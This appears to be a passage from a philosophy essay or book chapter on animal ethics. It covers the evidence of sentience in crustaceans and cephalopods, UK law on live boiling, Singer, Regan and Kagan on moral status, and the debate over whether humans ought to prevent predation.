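The principle of fair return gives us grounds to condemn a farmer who takes everything a hen produces and gives her only what keeps her laying, even if he has broken no agreement and she has no way to object. It also supports better conditions during an animal's working life and care after the animal is no longer useful. It explains why a sheepdog has claims on its shepherd that a stray does not.

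A hen's contribution to a farm cannot by itself explain why the farmer can owe her anything. A tractor also contributes, and nobody thinks the farmer owes it anything in return. The difference is that things can go well or badly for a hen, so the farmer can do something good for her in return. Given that, her contribution affects how much the farmer owes her, and for what.

Male chicks of egg-laying breeds are the clearest case. They will never lay eggs and grow too slowly to be worth raising for meat, so hatcheries worldwide kill several billion of them a year, usually within a day of hatching. Germany and France now restrict the practice. Such a chick has contributed nothing and never will, so fair return gives no reason to spare him, or even to kill him painlessly. Yet if it is wrong to hurt his sister for no good reason, it is hard to believe that his inability to lay eggs makes it acceptable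 to hurt him.

An act can be consistent with fair return and still be wrong. A person who owes the chick no repayment may still owe him something on other grounds, just as someone with no debts to a stranger may still not push him into a river. The same applies to the hare. The 1950 bird convention contains a small example of one such ground. Its signatories undertook to ban, at once or gradually, methods of catching birds, whether swallows or magpies, that kill them in large numbers or cause them "unnecessary suffering", including snares and the use of blinded birds as decoys.

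## Lobsters and crabs: protection on evidence of suffering

In November 2021 the British government agreed to extend an animal sentience bill, which had covered only vertebrates, to decapod crustaceans (including crabs, lobsters, crayfish and prawns) and cephalopod molluscs (including octopuses, squid and cuttlefish). Ministers were acting on a review they had commissioned from the London School of Economics, according to LSE's *Octopuses, crabs and lobsters to be recognised as sentient beings* (2021).

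The reviewers had to answer Bentham's question, whether lobsters can suffer. The case for including lobsters did not rest on anything they had done for people. Their high value to fishing crews was, if anything, a reason to leave them out. A lobster cannot keep an agreement, it has no leverage over the people who eat it, and few people are fond of it.

### Eight criteria

*Review of the Evidence of Sentience in Cephalopod Molluscs and Decapod Crustaceans* (Birch, Burn and colleagues, 2021) draws on more than 300 scientific studies. Jonathan Birch, a philosopher of science, led the group, which distinguishes sentience from nociception, the nervous system's detection of harmful stimuli. A person who touches a hot stove starts to pull her hand away before she feels the pain, so an animal's flinch is not good evidence that it feels anything.

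Scientists are confident that other mammals are sentient because their brains closely resemble human brains. This method fails for lobsters, whose ancestors separated from ours more than 500 million years ago. But an octopus's eye is also built very differently from a mammal's, and octopuses can see. Birch and colleagues therefore looked for a combination of eight features:

1. The animal has nociceptors, which are receptors for harmful stimuli.
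2. Its brain has regions that combine information from different senses.
3. Nerves connect the nociceptors to those regions.
4. Anaesthetics, painkillers, anti-anxiety drugs or the animal's own brain chemicals change its response to harm in the way one would expect if they affected pain or distress.
5. The animal weighs a threat against the chance of a reward.
6. It tends or guards the particular part of its body that is hurt.
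7. It learns to connect a harmless signal with harm, or learns new ways of avoiding harm.
8. When it is injured, it values a painkiller or anaesthetic, for example by going to a place where it can get one.

None of these criteria proves sentience by itself. A laboratory rat meets all eight, and a jellyfish does not convincingly meet any. The reviewers rated their confidence that each group of animals met each criterion, given the amount and quality of the evidence. They then counted the criteria that a group met with high or very high confidence. Seven or eight made the evidence of sentience "very strong", five or six "strong", three or four "substantial" and two "some". With one or none, they judged sentience unknown, or unlikely if good studies had shown that the other features were absent.

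| Animals | Criteria met with high or very high confidence | Evidence of sentience under the scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Octopuses | 7 | Very strong |
| True crabs | 5 | Strong |
| Squid and cuttlefish | 4 | Substantial |
| Clawed lobsters and crayfish | 3 | Substantial |
| Hermit crabs and their relatives | 3 | Substantial |
| Spiny lobsters | 2 | Some |
| Caridean shrimps (many cold-water prawns) | 2 | Some |
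| Penaeid shrimps (most farmed prawns) | 1 | Unknown |
| Nautiluses | 1 | Unknown |

(In their conclusions Birch and colleagues call the evidence for caridean shrimps substantial, but the confidence levels they give add up only to "some".)

The scheme is a rule of thumb, as its designers admit. It counts only successes, so animals that scientists have studied a lot tend to score better than those they have ignored. Octopuses and true crabs have had the most attention. The reviewers were not confident that any group had failed any criterion, but they had been asked to look at animals that already seemed likely to be sentient.

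### Shocking hermit crabs

Hermit crabs live in shells other animals have made, and they prefer some kinds to others. Mirjam Appel and Robert Elwood, at Queen's University Belfast, used this preference to test whether a crab weighs a threat against a reward. They gave crabs electric shocks inside their shells and recorded the voltage at which each crab left. If leaving is just a reflex, the kind of shell should make no difference to that voltage.

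The crabs seemed more willing to put up with electric shocks to keep the more popular kind of shell. On average, they left the less popular kind at 15.0 volts and the more popular kind at 17.7. In another experiment, where all the crabs received 8 volts, 8 of 22 (36%) left the less popular shells, compared with 4 of 33 (12%) in the more popular ones.

Birch and colleagues were cautious about these results. If shell quality made no difference, chance would produce a voltage gap this large in the predicted direction 4.65% of the time, just under the usual limit of 5%. But most researchers would also count equally large gaps in the other direction, which would raise the figure to 9.3%. The 8-volt result was also close to the limit, at 4.7%. The shells differed in shape too, so the wires may have touched the crab more closely in the less popular kind and given it a stronger shock.

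Barry Magee and Elwood later varied the smell of the water. Crabs that could smell a predator were much more likely to stay in their shells, even at 25 volts. The statistics were convincing this time, but a strong smell of mussel, which hermit crabs eat, had the same effect. So smell affects whether a crab leaves, but the experiment does not show that the crab is comparing the shock with the danger outside. The reviewers had only medium confidence that hermit crabs meet this criterion, and they did not count it towards their grade.

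An experiment on octopuses gave a much clearer result. Robyn Crook, a neurobiologist, let small octopuses choose among three chambers, then injected some of them with dilute acetic acid and confined them in the chamber they had liked best. The injured octopuses later avoided that chamber. If she then numbed the injured arm with lidocaine, a local anaesthetic, they came to prefer the chamber where they had received it. Octopuses injected with salt water showed neither change. Crook used only seven or eight animals in each group, but it is hard to explain why only injured octopuses would seek out an anaesthetic unless it relieved something unpleasant.

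When the review appeared, nobody had published a comparable test on any crab or lobster. Nobody had conclusively recorded from a nociceptor in a decapod either, and the reviewers inferred that decapods have them from their genes and from related animals such as insects. Part of the evidence for lobsters comes from crayfish. In one study of 267 crayfish, those stressed by electric fields avoided the bright arms of a maze, and an anti-anxiety drug led them to explore again. This is good evidence that the drug changes a state resembling anxiety, but it does not show whether that state feels like anything to the crayfish. Birch and colleagues accept that no list of behaviours or brain structures could settle that question with certainty.

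### Acting without certainty

They nevertheless recommended that British animal welfare law treat all cephalopods and all decapods as sentient, including penaeid shrimps. The law already protects every mammal, although much of the evidence about mammals comes from laboratory rats. A law that covered crabs but not lobsters would confuse people and make an animal's protection depend on which species researchers found convenient to keep.

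Birch had defended this kind of caution in *Animal Sentience and the Precautionary Principle* (2017), adapting an idea from environmental policy. He argued that when animals are at risk of serious harm, uncertainty about their sentience is not a reason to delay cost-effective protection. He proposed protecting a whole order of animals once there was one credible sign of sentience in one of its species, a lower bar than the 2021 review used.

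The argument is that wrongly assuming lobsters feel pain is a less serious mistake than wrongly assuming they don't. A cook who learns to kill them quickly has wasted a little effort if they feel nothing, but a cook who boils them alive may cause extreme suffering if they do feel pain. That suffering could last up to two and a half minutes, because intense nerve activity can continue for that long after a lobster enters the water.

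Birch requires some evidence of sentience before any precaution is due, because nobody can be certain that plants or thermostats lack it either. In *The Edge of Sentience* (2024) he calls a being a "sentience candidate" if the evidence makes its sentience a realistic possibility. He argues that society should then take precautions in proportion to the risk. He thinks panels of ordinary citizens should judge what is proportionate, because experts on crab nerves have no special authority on how much fishing communities should give up to reduce a risk to crabs.

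The evidence of sentience is strongest for octopuses, but Birch and colleagues concluded that no humane way of killing cephalopods was commercially practical on a large scale. They recommended more research and codes of practice rather than an end to octopus and squid fishing. This may be a sensible compromise, but octopuses got less help than crabs, despite the stronger evidence, because helping them would have been more expensive.

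### What the Act requires

The UK's *Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022* defines "animal" as any vertebrate other than a human, any cephalopod and any decapod. Ministers can add other invertebrates if both Houses of Parliament approve.

The Secretary of State must maintain an Animal Sentience Committee. The committee may report on whether the government has given "all due regard" to how a policy might harm the welfare of animals as sentient beings, and may recommend what the government should do. The Secretary of State must then respond to Parliament within three months, not counting long recesses.

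The government does not have to follow the committee's recommendations, and hurting a lobster is not an offence under the Act. The committee need not examine every policy, and it cannot examine policies on matters that the Scottish, Welsh or Northern Irish legislatures control. Its recommendations must respect religious rites, cultural traditions and regional heritage. A minister said that the change would have "no direct impact" on the shellfish industry, as Surge's *UK declares shellfish sentient but with “no direct impact” on industry* reported.

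The Animal Welfare Act 2006, which contains the main offence of causing unnecessary suffering, still did not cover decapods or cephalopods as it reached its twentieth anniversary, according to Crustacean Compassion's *Join the #PodSquad*. The law on animal experiments covers cephalopods but not decapods, and PETA UK's *Tell the Government to Close the Loophole* asks ministers to add decapods. In 2021, Birch and colleagues had recommended closing both gaps.

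### Live boiling in 2026

The rules on slaughter give lobsters more protection. Regulations made in Wales in 2014 and in England in 2015 forbid people to cause avoidable pain, distress or suffering when they kill an animal, including an invertebrate. In a letter to Welsh ministers, reproduced in UK Human Rights Blog's *Decapod Crustaceans under the Law* (2026), the Animal Law Foundation, a charity, argued that these regulations already make live boiling unlawful. A skilled person can kill a lobster in ten seconds by cutting it in half lengthwise, so the minutes of suffering in boiling water are avoidable.

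Defra accepted the main point for England in December 2025. Restaurant Online's *Live boiling of crustaceans ruled incompatible with welfare law* (2025) reported that Defra had promised guidance on which ways of killing decapods are lawful, and that the guidance would make clear that live boiling is not acceptable. FoodNavigator's *Why live boiling crustaceans is set to be banned in the UK* (2026) described this as a plan for a ban by 2030, and said that Switzerland, Norway and New Zealand already have one. But The Staff Canteen's *UK government maintains plan to end boiling of live crustaceans* pointed out that Defra's strategy contained neither a ban nor a timetable, and that restaurants had received no guidance. The shellfish trade association, SAGB (2026), thought the regulations probably did apply, but was also waiting to learn what they meant in practice.

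The Welsh government gave the charity a similar answer in the summer of 2026. Neve's *Welsh Government considers legislation to prevent lobsters being boiled alive* reports that the government called boiling animals alive unacceptable, and that Gruffydd, the minister behind the hare proposal, had asked an expert committee to review how people catch, land and handle decapods. Hedges, a member of the Welsh parliament, replied in *The Welsh Government says boiling lobsters alive is wrong* that the review should not delay action on boiling. Hedges wrote that cooks were still putting conscious lobsters into boiling water while ministers worked on guidance with Defra.

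The two governments say live boiling is not an acceptable way to kill a lobster, but cooks still do it, and the official guidance is unfinished. The protection also covers only "avoidable" pain, which includes pain that a cook could easily prevent but not pain that would be expensive to prevent, and it does not stop lobsters from being killed.

### Singer and Regan on killing

Most people seem to accept that if lobsters feel pain, their pain matters. In a YouGov poll cited by Restaurant Online, almost 80% of the British public thought it unacceptable to boil crabs and lobsters alive if they experience pain. Philosophers who agree that such pain matters still disagree about what else follows, particularly about killing.

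In *Animal Liberation* (1975), Singer explains equal consideration by comparing slaps to a horse and a baby. A slap that makes the baby cry may hardly bother the horse, whose skin is thicker, so the principle does not require people to treat the two alike. But some harder blow would hurt the horse as much as the slap hurts the baby, and Singer thinks there is as much reason not to strike that blow as not to slap the baby. In that book Singer also suggested that sentience probably ends somewhere between a shrimp and an oyster, which would mean that lobsters are protected.

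Equal consideration does not make all killing equally bad. Singer holds that a being that sees itself as existing over time, and has wishes for its future, loses more by dying than one that lives from moment to moment. In *Practical Ethics* (1979), he argued that painlessly killing an animal of the second kind might be permissible if another animal with an equally pleasant life replaced it. If lobsters have no wishes about next week, he could object strongly to boiling them alive but much less to killing them with a quick cut.

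Regan thought this missed what is wrong with killing. In *The Case for Animal Rights* (1983) he objected that utilitarians treat individuals like cups, valuing only the pleasure they contain. He argued that all subjects of a life have equal inherent value, so nobody may harm one merely to produce a better overall result. Even a painless death takes away everything the animal had to look forward to. Regan therefore called for an end to commercial animal farming, even by farmers who treat their animals kindly.

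Singer and Regan also differ on trade-offs. If a painful experiment on a few animals would prevent much more suffering, and nothing else would, Singer has to accept it, though he adds that people should then be equally willing to experiment on humans with similar mental capacities. Regan forbids the experiment, but he allows harm in emergencies where someone will be harmed whatever is done. He imagines four people and a dog in a lifeboat that can hold only four, and says that the dog should go overboard because a dog loses less by dying than a person does. He says this would be right even if a million dogs had to die to save the four people.

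Regan's theory is stricter than Singer's, but it may not cover lobsters. He applied it with confidence to mammals at least a year old. Meeting the eight criteria is evidence that an animal can feel, but being the subject of a life requires more than feeling. Regan left open whether other beings might have inherent value on different grounds, so he doesn't exclude lobsters, but he gives little reason to include them, and Singer's theory offers more support for protecting them.

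Birch doesn't take sides between Singer and Regan. He relies on a duty to avoid causing needless suffering, which followers of both can accept, as can many people who reject both. Even Carruthers, who denies that animals have moral standing, could support a ban out of respect for people who mind. This broad appeal makes Birch's approach useful to a government. But because the duty concerns only suffering, his approach doesn't address whether killing a lobster painlessly wrongs it.

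### Comparing a lobster's pain with a person's

Equal consideration requires people to compare pains across species, and nobody knows how to do this well. Even a perfect version of the hermit crab experiments would show only how a crab ranks a shock against the loss of its shell, not whether the shock hurts the crab as much as a pinprick hurts a human or as much as a broken leg does.

Some researchers count neurons, assuming that a bigger brain can produce more intense feelings, but intensity may not depend on brain size. The biologist Richard Dawkins has suggested that a less intelligent animal might even need stronger pain to learn the same lesson. Researchers at Rethink Priorities, a think tank, looked instead at dozens of traits that might be related to the capacity for welfare. Their middle estimate was that the range between the best and worst a shrimp can feel is about 3% of the human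 range. The estimate had an enormous margin of error and depended heavily on which traits they thought relevant.

Singer replies that people rarely need precise comparisons. Even if they stopped hurting animals only where the human interest at stake was plainly smaller, they would have to change a great deal. This reply works well for boiling. A cook can see without a precise comparison that two minutes in boiling water matter more than the trouble of learning to use a knife, provided that a lobster's pain counts for anything much. The reply is less helpful when protecting an animal would take away someone's living. Neve reports that shellfish make up 90% of the catch landed in Wales, so a ban on catching them would threaten livelihoods there far more than a rule about how to kill them.

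### Very large numbers

Another worry is that small animals are so numerous that their interests would overwhelm ours. Rethink Priorities has estimated that about 230 billion farmed shrimps are alive at any time. If all of them were suffering, and each one's suffering counted for 3% of a person's, their combined suffering would count the same as that of 6.9 billion people, which is most of humanity. Someone who simply adds up welfare might then have to put shrimp farming ahead of almost every human problem.

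The total depends heavily on how much a shrimp's suffering counts and how long it lasts. If it counts for 0.03% of a person's rather than 3%, the figure falls to 69 million people, about the population of the United Kingdom. The same think tank estimates that farmers kill roughly 440 billion shrimps a year. If each suffered for only ten minutes while dying, the 3% weighting would give the equivalent of about 16 minutes of suffering a year for every person alive. Most farmed shrimps are also penaeids, the decapods for which the reviewers found the weakest evidence of suffering.

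None of this removes the problem, because even a tiny weight adds up with enough animals. A sentientist can refuse to add and instead compare individuals one at a time, as with Sesha and the million headaches. She can then hold that no shrimp has as strong a complaint as a person who would starve. But if numbers never matter, hurting a billion shrimps is no worse than hurting one, which is hard to believe. She could let numbers decide only among complaints of roughly similar strength, but she would still need to know how a shrimp's worst pain compares with a human's.

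A utilitarian is more likely to accept the conclusion. If billions of shrimps really are in agony, she may say, this is a very large moral problem that people have overlooked because shrimps are small and strange. That seems right to me in principle only if the evidence about shrimps improves, and it does not follow that people must give up everything for them in the meantime. Some measures that would help cost little. Shrimp farms commonly cut off a breeding female's eyestalks to make her produce eggs sooner. Birch and colleagues cite trials suggesting that farms can stay profitable without doing this, and that females left intact breed better and have hardier young.

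### Equal or graded status

In *How to Count Animals, more or less* (2019), the American philosopher Shelly Kagan argues that moral status comes in degrees, and that beings with more sophisticated mental capacities have more of it. He thinks sentientists are wrong to give every sentient being the same status. On his view, lobsters would count, but a lobster's pain would matter less than an equally bad pain in a dog, and a dog's less than a person's.

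Kagan's claim applies even when a person and a lobster have the same amount at stake. If both were in equally intense pain for equally long, and a vet had one dose of painkiller, Kagan would see a reason to prefer the person, but Singer would not. Singer does agree that people usually have more at stake, because death normally takes more from a person than from a lobster, and a person may also suffer from dread or humiliation.

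Kagan's most interesting argument concerns fairness. Many people think benefits matter more when they go to those who are worse off. Suppose a person's life contains 60 units of welfare and a mouse's contains 5, because a mouse's life is short and simple. If both have the same moral status, people should apparently give up a great deal to improve the lives of mice, since mice are far worse off. Kagan finds this absurd, and holds that a mouse with a good life for a mouse has no complaint that a person is doing better.

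A sentientist can answer that the absurdity comes from the principle of giving priority to the worse off. Singer, who wants to do the most good overall, can favour the person whenever she would gain more from the same help. But sentientists who accept that principle cannot give this answer, and Kagan's argument is a serious problem for them.

Sentientists have a stronger reply about pain. It is hard to see why the ability to plan a career or do algebra should make a toothache matter more, unless it makes the toothache worse. Graded status could also lower the standing of Sesha, whose mental capacities are limited. Kagan gives some extra status to beings who could have been persons, but this has the same problem as other appeals to what she might have been. Graded status could also rank some other beings above people, just as it ranks people above lobsters.

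Kagan's view is more plausible about killing, where planning and memory affect what a being loses by dying. But Singer can explain that difference by the size of the loss, without saying that the being itself counts for less. Their disagreement matters little for a lobster boiled alive, because even if its pain had a tenth of the weight of a person's, two minutes of that pain would still outweigh the few seconds of work a trained cook needs to kill it first.

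## The lion and the gazelle

In his 1892 book *Animals' Rights*, the English campaigner Henry Salt argued that animals have rights if humans do. He took his idea of a right from the philosopher Herbert Spencer, who held that each person may do as he likes provided he does not infringe the equal freedom of anyone else. Salt claimed a measure of this "restricted freedom" for animals because they too have characters and lives of their own.

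If animals had rights, the Scottish philosopher David George Ritchie asked in *Natural Rights* (1894), "must we not protect the weak among them against the strong?" People might have to execute blackbirds and thrushes for eating worms, or starve them slowly by caging them for life on a vegetarian diet. They might also have to keep the cat in at night to stop her killing mice. Ritchie was mocking Salt, but Spencer's formula makes the question hard to avoid, since a lion that eats a gazelle certainly infringes the gazelle's freedom.

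Salt (1900), in *The Rights of Animals*, disputed Ritchie's denial that animals have rights, and Ritchie (1900) replied under the same title in the journal's next issue. In *Have Animals Rights?* (1907–8), Salt returns to Ritchie's claim that the law protects animals only as it protects ancient monuments, and points out that a man may smash his own picture but not his own cat. He says that people owe a carthorse a return for its services, and that although they owe wild animals no such return, they must do them "no unnecessary wrong". This leaves open what to do about the lion. Salt also recommends an old rule that people should treat an animal as they would want to be treated if they were that animal. The rule gives conflicting answers during a hunt, because a person imagining being the gazelle would want to be rescued, while a person imagining being the lion would want to eat.

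Some hunters willingly accepted the duty that Ritchie thought absurd. Salt (1914), in *Sportsmen’s Fallacies*, quotes a big-game hunter who defended shooting lions because they prey on harmless animals, and an editor who said that the death of a fox saves many rabbits, leverets and chickens. Salt answered that hunters could not take credit for killing foxes while also claiming to preserve them, and that cruelty among animals does not excuse cruelty by people. These are good replies to hunters, but they don't answer Ritchie's question about what someone who really cared about the leverets ought to do.

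### The argument from absurdity

Ritchie's challenge has the form of a *reductio ad absurdum*, an argument that rejects a claim because something absurd follows from it:

1. If gazelles have rights, people have a duty to protect them from whatever would kill them.
2. Lions kill gazelles.
3. So if gazelles have rights, people have a duty to protect them from lions.
4. It is absurd to suppose that people have such a duty.
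5. So gazelles have no rights.

Nobody can deny premise 2, which leaves premises 1 and 4 open to dispute. The philosopher Stephen Clark, whose article *The Rights of Wild Things* (1979) revived the debate, thought that the duty to protect prey either does not follow, follows only in theory, or is not absurd. Nearly every later reply takes one of these three positions.

The argument also threatens views based on suffering rather than rights, because anyone who thinks that a gazelle's suffering matters can ask why it should stop mattering when a lion causes it. In 1984, the environmental philosopher Mark Sagoff sharpened the challenge. He argued that society has to satisfy people's basic rights as well as respect them, so defenders of animals who let nearly all wild animals die horribly are hypocrites.

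But a baby has rights too, and nobody finds it absurd that people must protect her from lions. So the absurdity in premise 4 must come from something else. One possibility is that gazelles don't matter enough, which is what Ritchie was trying to prove. Another is that protecting every gazelle from every lion would be an enormous job and probably end in disaster. In that case, the argument shows only that trying to do it is a bad idea.

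### How the three views judge the hunt

A contractarian can easily answer Ritchie. Neither the lion nor the gazelle can keep a bargain, so she owes nothing to either. She might protect the lion because tourists pay to see it, or shoot it because it eats cattle. But her answer also means that she has no direct duty to the gazelle, even when a person is tormenting it.

A contractualist's verdict depends on how she has repaired the theory. If moral status requires belonging to a kind that can reason, or being able to trust people, she owes neither animal a justification. If every being with a point of view has a trustee, the gazelle's trustee will object to leaving her to the lion, and the lion's trustee will object to letting him starve. Each animal stands to lose its life, so the two objections are about equally strong when compared one to one. A lion eats many gazelles over the years, but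 contractualists are reluctant to add up complaints, and it isn't clear whether they should decide this case by numbers.

Sentientists have a reason to help the gazelle, because it suffers when it is eaten, whether by a lion or a human. They also have a reason not to starve the lion, which can suffer just as much and has no other way to live. They have to weigh these reasons against each other, unless they can show that they have no responsibility to intervene in the hunt.

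### Whether a lion can violate a right

Regan tried to show this by denying premise 1. On his theory, a right protects its holder against injustice, and only a moral agent can commit an injustice. A lion is not a moral agent, so it violates no rights when it kills a gazelle, and people have no duty of justice to stop it.

But a lion that attacks a child violates no rights either, and anyone who could safely drive it off would still have to do so. Dale Jamieson, an American philosopher, pressed the point with five versions of a story in which a boulder rolls towards a man whom you could save with a shout. In the first three, a woman pushes the boulder on purpose, dislodges it with a careless step, or dislodges it by sneezing. In the fourth a wolf knocks it loose, and in the fifth a landslide does. On Regan's theory, justice seems to require you to shout only when someone has done wrong, but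 it would be monstrous to keep quiet in the other cases.

Regan replied that he had never denied other duties to help, and regretted saying so little about them. A general duty of beneficence, or doing good to others, could require the shout. This would explain why we should help the man and the child, but it also reopens the question of whether we should help the gazelle, which would benefit too.

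Josh Milburn, a British philosopher, tries to repair the theory without appealing to beneficence. In *Rabbits, stoats and the predator problem* (2015), he argues that moral agents can be more or less responsible for what a predator does. A wolf that kills a deer in remote woodland violates no rights, but zookeepers who put a deer in a wolf's enclosure violate the deer's rights. People who let a pet cat out to hunt are partly responsible for the mice she kills. If a lion is stalking a child, somebody has probably left the child where she should not be, so she is the victim of an injustice and has a claim to protection that the gazelle usually lacks.

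Milburn applies the same idea to a toddler who has found a knife and is about to cut his sleeping father's throat. The toddler cannot violate his father's rights, but whoever left the knife within reach can, so the watching mother must step in. Milburn accepts that if a man is walking towards a deep pit and nobody is at fault, he has no right to be warned, though it would be callous not to warn him.

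The account works well for cats and zoos. It also makes people partly responsible for predators they have taken to new countries, such as those New Zealand is now trying to wipe out. But it gives an odd reason for saving the child. Suppose a flood has swept her into the lion's territory and nobody was negligent. Her claim to help is surely just as strong, and a rescuer does not first need to find out whether anyone was negligent.

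Rainer Ebert and Tibor Machan offer a libertarian alternative, in which justice never requires anyone to assist and duties to save the child come from special relationships, such as those her parents or school have with her. Milburn objects that this would make it just for a passing stranger to watch the lion eat her, even if he could have stopped it without any loss to himself or the lion.

### Competence and sovereignty

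Another reason Regan gave for leaving wild animals alone is that they are generally competent to get on with their own lives, while young children are not and so need help that gazelles don't. Gazelles are competent to find grass, but not to escape a lion that has already caught them. An adult hiker is also generally competent, and no one would use that as a reason not to rescue her from a lion.

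McMahan replies that Regan has confused species with individuals. A prey species may survive while most of its members die young. In some species, only about 1% of those born reach adulthood.

In *Zoopolis*, Donaldson and Kymlicka argue that wild animals' competence makes their communities sovereign, somewhat as nations are, with a right to their territory and to run their own affairs there. Humans who enter that territory are visitors. They may rescue an animal that has fallen through ice, or prevent a catastrophe such as a new disease that would destroy the whole community, but they may not manage everyday predation.

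Milburn tests this with an imaginary country called Husbandria, where marauders live entirely by raiding peaceful farmers. The marauders eventually kill nearly every farmer, but enough are always alive to keep the country going. Other countries would call Husbandria a failed state and feel obliged to intervene. Donaldson and Kymlicka answer that predation is not a failure in an animal community, because it is one of the conditions that define the community and animals respond to it competently, but the marauders could defend raiding in the same way.

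It is also not obvious that lions and gazelles belong to a single community. If they are two nations living on the same land, the lions are waging a permanent war on the gazelles.

Donaldson and Kymlicka's argument about risk is stronger. People accept some danger to their children because a life without any would be a kind of imprisonment. To make a gazelle completely safe, someone would have to fence her in, feed her and decide which other animals she could meet. She would plausibly be worse off. This is a strong argument against turning the savannah into a well-run zoo, but a weaker justification for the amount of danger gazelles live with, which no parent would accept for the sake of a child's freedom.

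Sovereignty is not a very convincing description of how lions and gazelles relate to each other. It is more useful as a limit on people, who harm wild animals far more by ploughing up and fencing their land than they could help them by chasing off lions.

### Killing in order to live

Cochrane, who proposed labour rights for working animals, gives a simpler reply in *Animal Rights without Liberation* (2012). He suggests that prey have no right not to be killed by predators, since predators such as stoats must kill to survive, unlike humans, who can live without eating chickens. People therefore have to choose between the predator's life and the prey's, and since interfering is usually more trouble than not, their general policy should be to leave both alone.

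The lion's need for meat best explains why nobody blames it. But a need does not usually cancel someone else's claim. A man who will die without a new kidney may not take mine. If a starving lion had nothing to eat except a child, the child would still have a claim to be protected, and most people who agree with Cochrane about gazelles would shoot the lion to save the child.

Milburn also doubts that the choice is always between one life and another. A pet ferret needs animal protein, but its owner could feed it scavenged carcasses, eggs, meat grown from cells, or shellfish that probably feel nothing. Local enthusiasts could do the same for a few stoats on a small island. Nobody can currently do it for all the lions in Africa, so Cochrane's reply still holds for most wild predators. But that reply depends on what people can provide, which may change.

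### Nussbaum and Korsgaard

Nussbaum is one of the few well-known philosophers to argue for protecting gazelles from predators. In *Frontiers of Justice* (2006) she writes that an agonising death is just as bad for a gazelle when a tiger causes it as when a human does, and that this gives people a similar reason to prevent it when they can do so without doing greater harm. She cautiously looks forward to "the gradual supplanting of the natural by the just".

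Nussbaum's capabilities approach is based on what each kind of animal needs to flourish, which for a tiger would seem to include hunting. She replies that a tiger needs to use its strength and skill, but that a just society doesn't have to protect its killing of gazelles. She describes a zoo that gave its tiger a heavy ball on a rope to attack instead. When elk become too numerous, she would prefer contraception to hunting, and would rather have a good marksman kill them than a pack of wolves. But she also calls it morally repugnant for humans to rule over animals as benevolent despots, and values a species' ability to settle some matters for itself. Providing tigers with substitutes for prey and elk with contraception would seem to require the kind of rule she rejects.

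In *Justice for Animals* (2023), Nussbaum focuses mainly on places where people already manage the animals. She thinks few places are left where they don't. She also objects to safari companies treating a kill as entertainment for customers.

The political theorist David Schlosberg has tried to reconcile the capabilities approach with predation by suggesting that part of a prey animal's flourishing is to become food for others. A species of antelope may well owe its speed to the cats that chased its ancestors, but it is hard to see how being eaten benefits the slowest antelope.

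In *Fellow Creatures* (2018), Korsgaard takes seriously the question of whether to abolish predation. She holds that nothing is simply good, only good for some creature. A kill is good for the lion and bad for the gazelle, and the two do not add up to something good or bad for the savannah. If so, replacing lions with gentler animals would not make things better for any lion, because the new animals would be different individuals. The view also makes it hard to say why a hundred deaths on the plain should be worse than one, which most people will find hard to accept. It does not justify ignoring the gazelle, since Korsgaard still counts the gazelle's pain as a reason to act.

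### Whether intervention would make things worse

In 1973 David Rosinger wrote to Singer to ask whether people should stop lions from killing gazelles. Singer replied that people should leave wildlife alone, because their past attempts to reshape nature suggested that they would cause more suffering than they prevented. He added that interfering would be right if people could be reasonably certain that it would greatly reduce killing and suffering in the long run.

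Milburn imagines Rabbit Isle, a small place where rabbits and stoats live in a stable balance. One hot summer the last pond begins to dry up. Experts are nearly certain that they can top it up from a reservoir without side effects, and that otherwise every rabbit and stoat will die. Singer would have to approve of bringing the water. If ecologists later learned enough to protect the rabbits from the stoats just as safely, he would have to approve of that too, and he should probably want someone to fund the research. The lack of complete certainty isn't a good reason to object, since a doctor who sets a broken leg can't be certain of all the consequences either.

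Milburn thinks this reply fails to answer Ritchie because it depends on ignorance and will weaken as people learn more. That seems too harsh. If protecting gazelles sounds absurd because it would be a disaster, it should sound less absurd as the risk of disaster shrinks. Singer's answer follows Clark's middle route, on which the duty exists in theory but the facts currently stand in the way of acting on it.

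An invented herd shows what some of those facts might be. A plain supports 1,000 gazelles, with 300 births and 300 deaths a year. Lions cause 150 of the deaths, and hunger, disease and accidents cause the rest. If the lions disappear, the first year still brings 300 births but only about 150 deaths, so the herd grows to about 1,150. It keeps growing until food runs short, and settles at, say, 1,500.

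Once the herd has settled, deaths must equal births again, or it would still be growing or shrinking. So removing the lions cannot reduce the number of deaths in the long run unless it reduces the number of births. If the gazelles keep having 30 young a year for every 100 animals, there will be 450 births and 450 deaths. But hungry females usually breed less, and if the rate falls to 24 per 100, there will be 360 of each. Either way, more gazelles die each year than when there were lions, all from causes other than lions.

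The animals may not live longer without lions. In a herd of stable size, the average lifespan is the size of the herd divided by the number of deaths a year. With lions, that is 1,000 ÷ 300, or three years and four months. Without lions, but with the same rate of breeding, it is 1,500 ÷ 450, which is the same. The table adds a case in which people use contraceptives to keep the herd at 1,000 after the lions have gone.

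| The herd once it has settled | Size | Births and deaths a year | Deaths by lions | Other deaths | Average life |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With lions | 1,000 | 300 | 150 | 150 | 3 years 4 months |
| No lions, same rate of breeding | 1,500 | 450 | 0 | 450 | 3 years 4 months |
| No lions, slower breeding because of hunger | 1,500 | 360 | 0 | 360 | 4 years 2 months |
| No lions, contraceptives | 1,000 | 150 | 0 | 150 | 6 years 8 months |

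How the gazelles die also matters. If a lion takes ten minutes to kill a gazelle and every other death takes two weeks, the herd spends 25 hours a year being killed by lions and 2,100 days dying in other ways. Without lions, and with slower breeding, it spends 5,040 days a year dying in those other ways. Removing the lions and slowing breeding would therefore reduce the suffering involved in dying only if a minute in a lion's jaws were more than about 2,800 times as bad as a minute of slow dying.

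A real plain would be more complicated. The figures leave out the fear of lions, which may spoil many ordinary days, and the 500 extra gazelles, who may mostly enjoy being alive. On the other hand, lions tend to catch weak animals, some of which would have starved that winter anyway, and a large herd can damage its pasture so badly that the plain ends up supporting fewer than 1,000.

With contraceptives, the number of deaths halves, the average life doubles, and no more animals starve than before. But the lower birth rate causes this, and if people stopped supplying the contraceptives, the herd would begin to grow towards 1,500, with no lions to stop it.

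### McMahan's conditional argument

In *The Moral Problem of Predation* (2015), Jeff McMahan argues that if people could reduce predation without causing greater harm, they would have a strong moral reason to do so. He accepts that at present they mostly can't.

The argument is that suffering is bad for whoever feels it, which gives anyone who can prevent it some reason to do so. The reason not to cause suffering is usually stronger than the reason to prevent it, so eating factory-farmed meat is harder to justify than letting lions hunt. But the reason to prevent suffering still counts, and predation causes a vast amount of it. A kill can take a quarter of an hour or more, and it also deprives prey of the lives they would have had. McMahan thinks many prey probably suffer terribly. Some badly injured people have gone numb, and prey might too, but other people who survived animal attacks remember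 agony.

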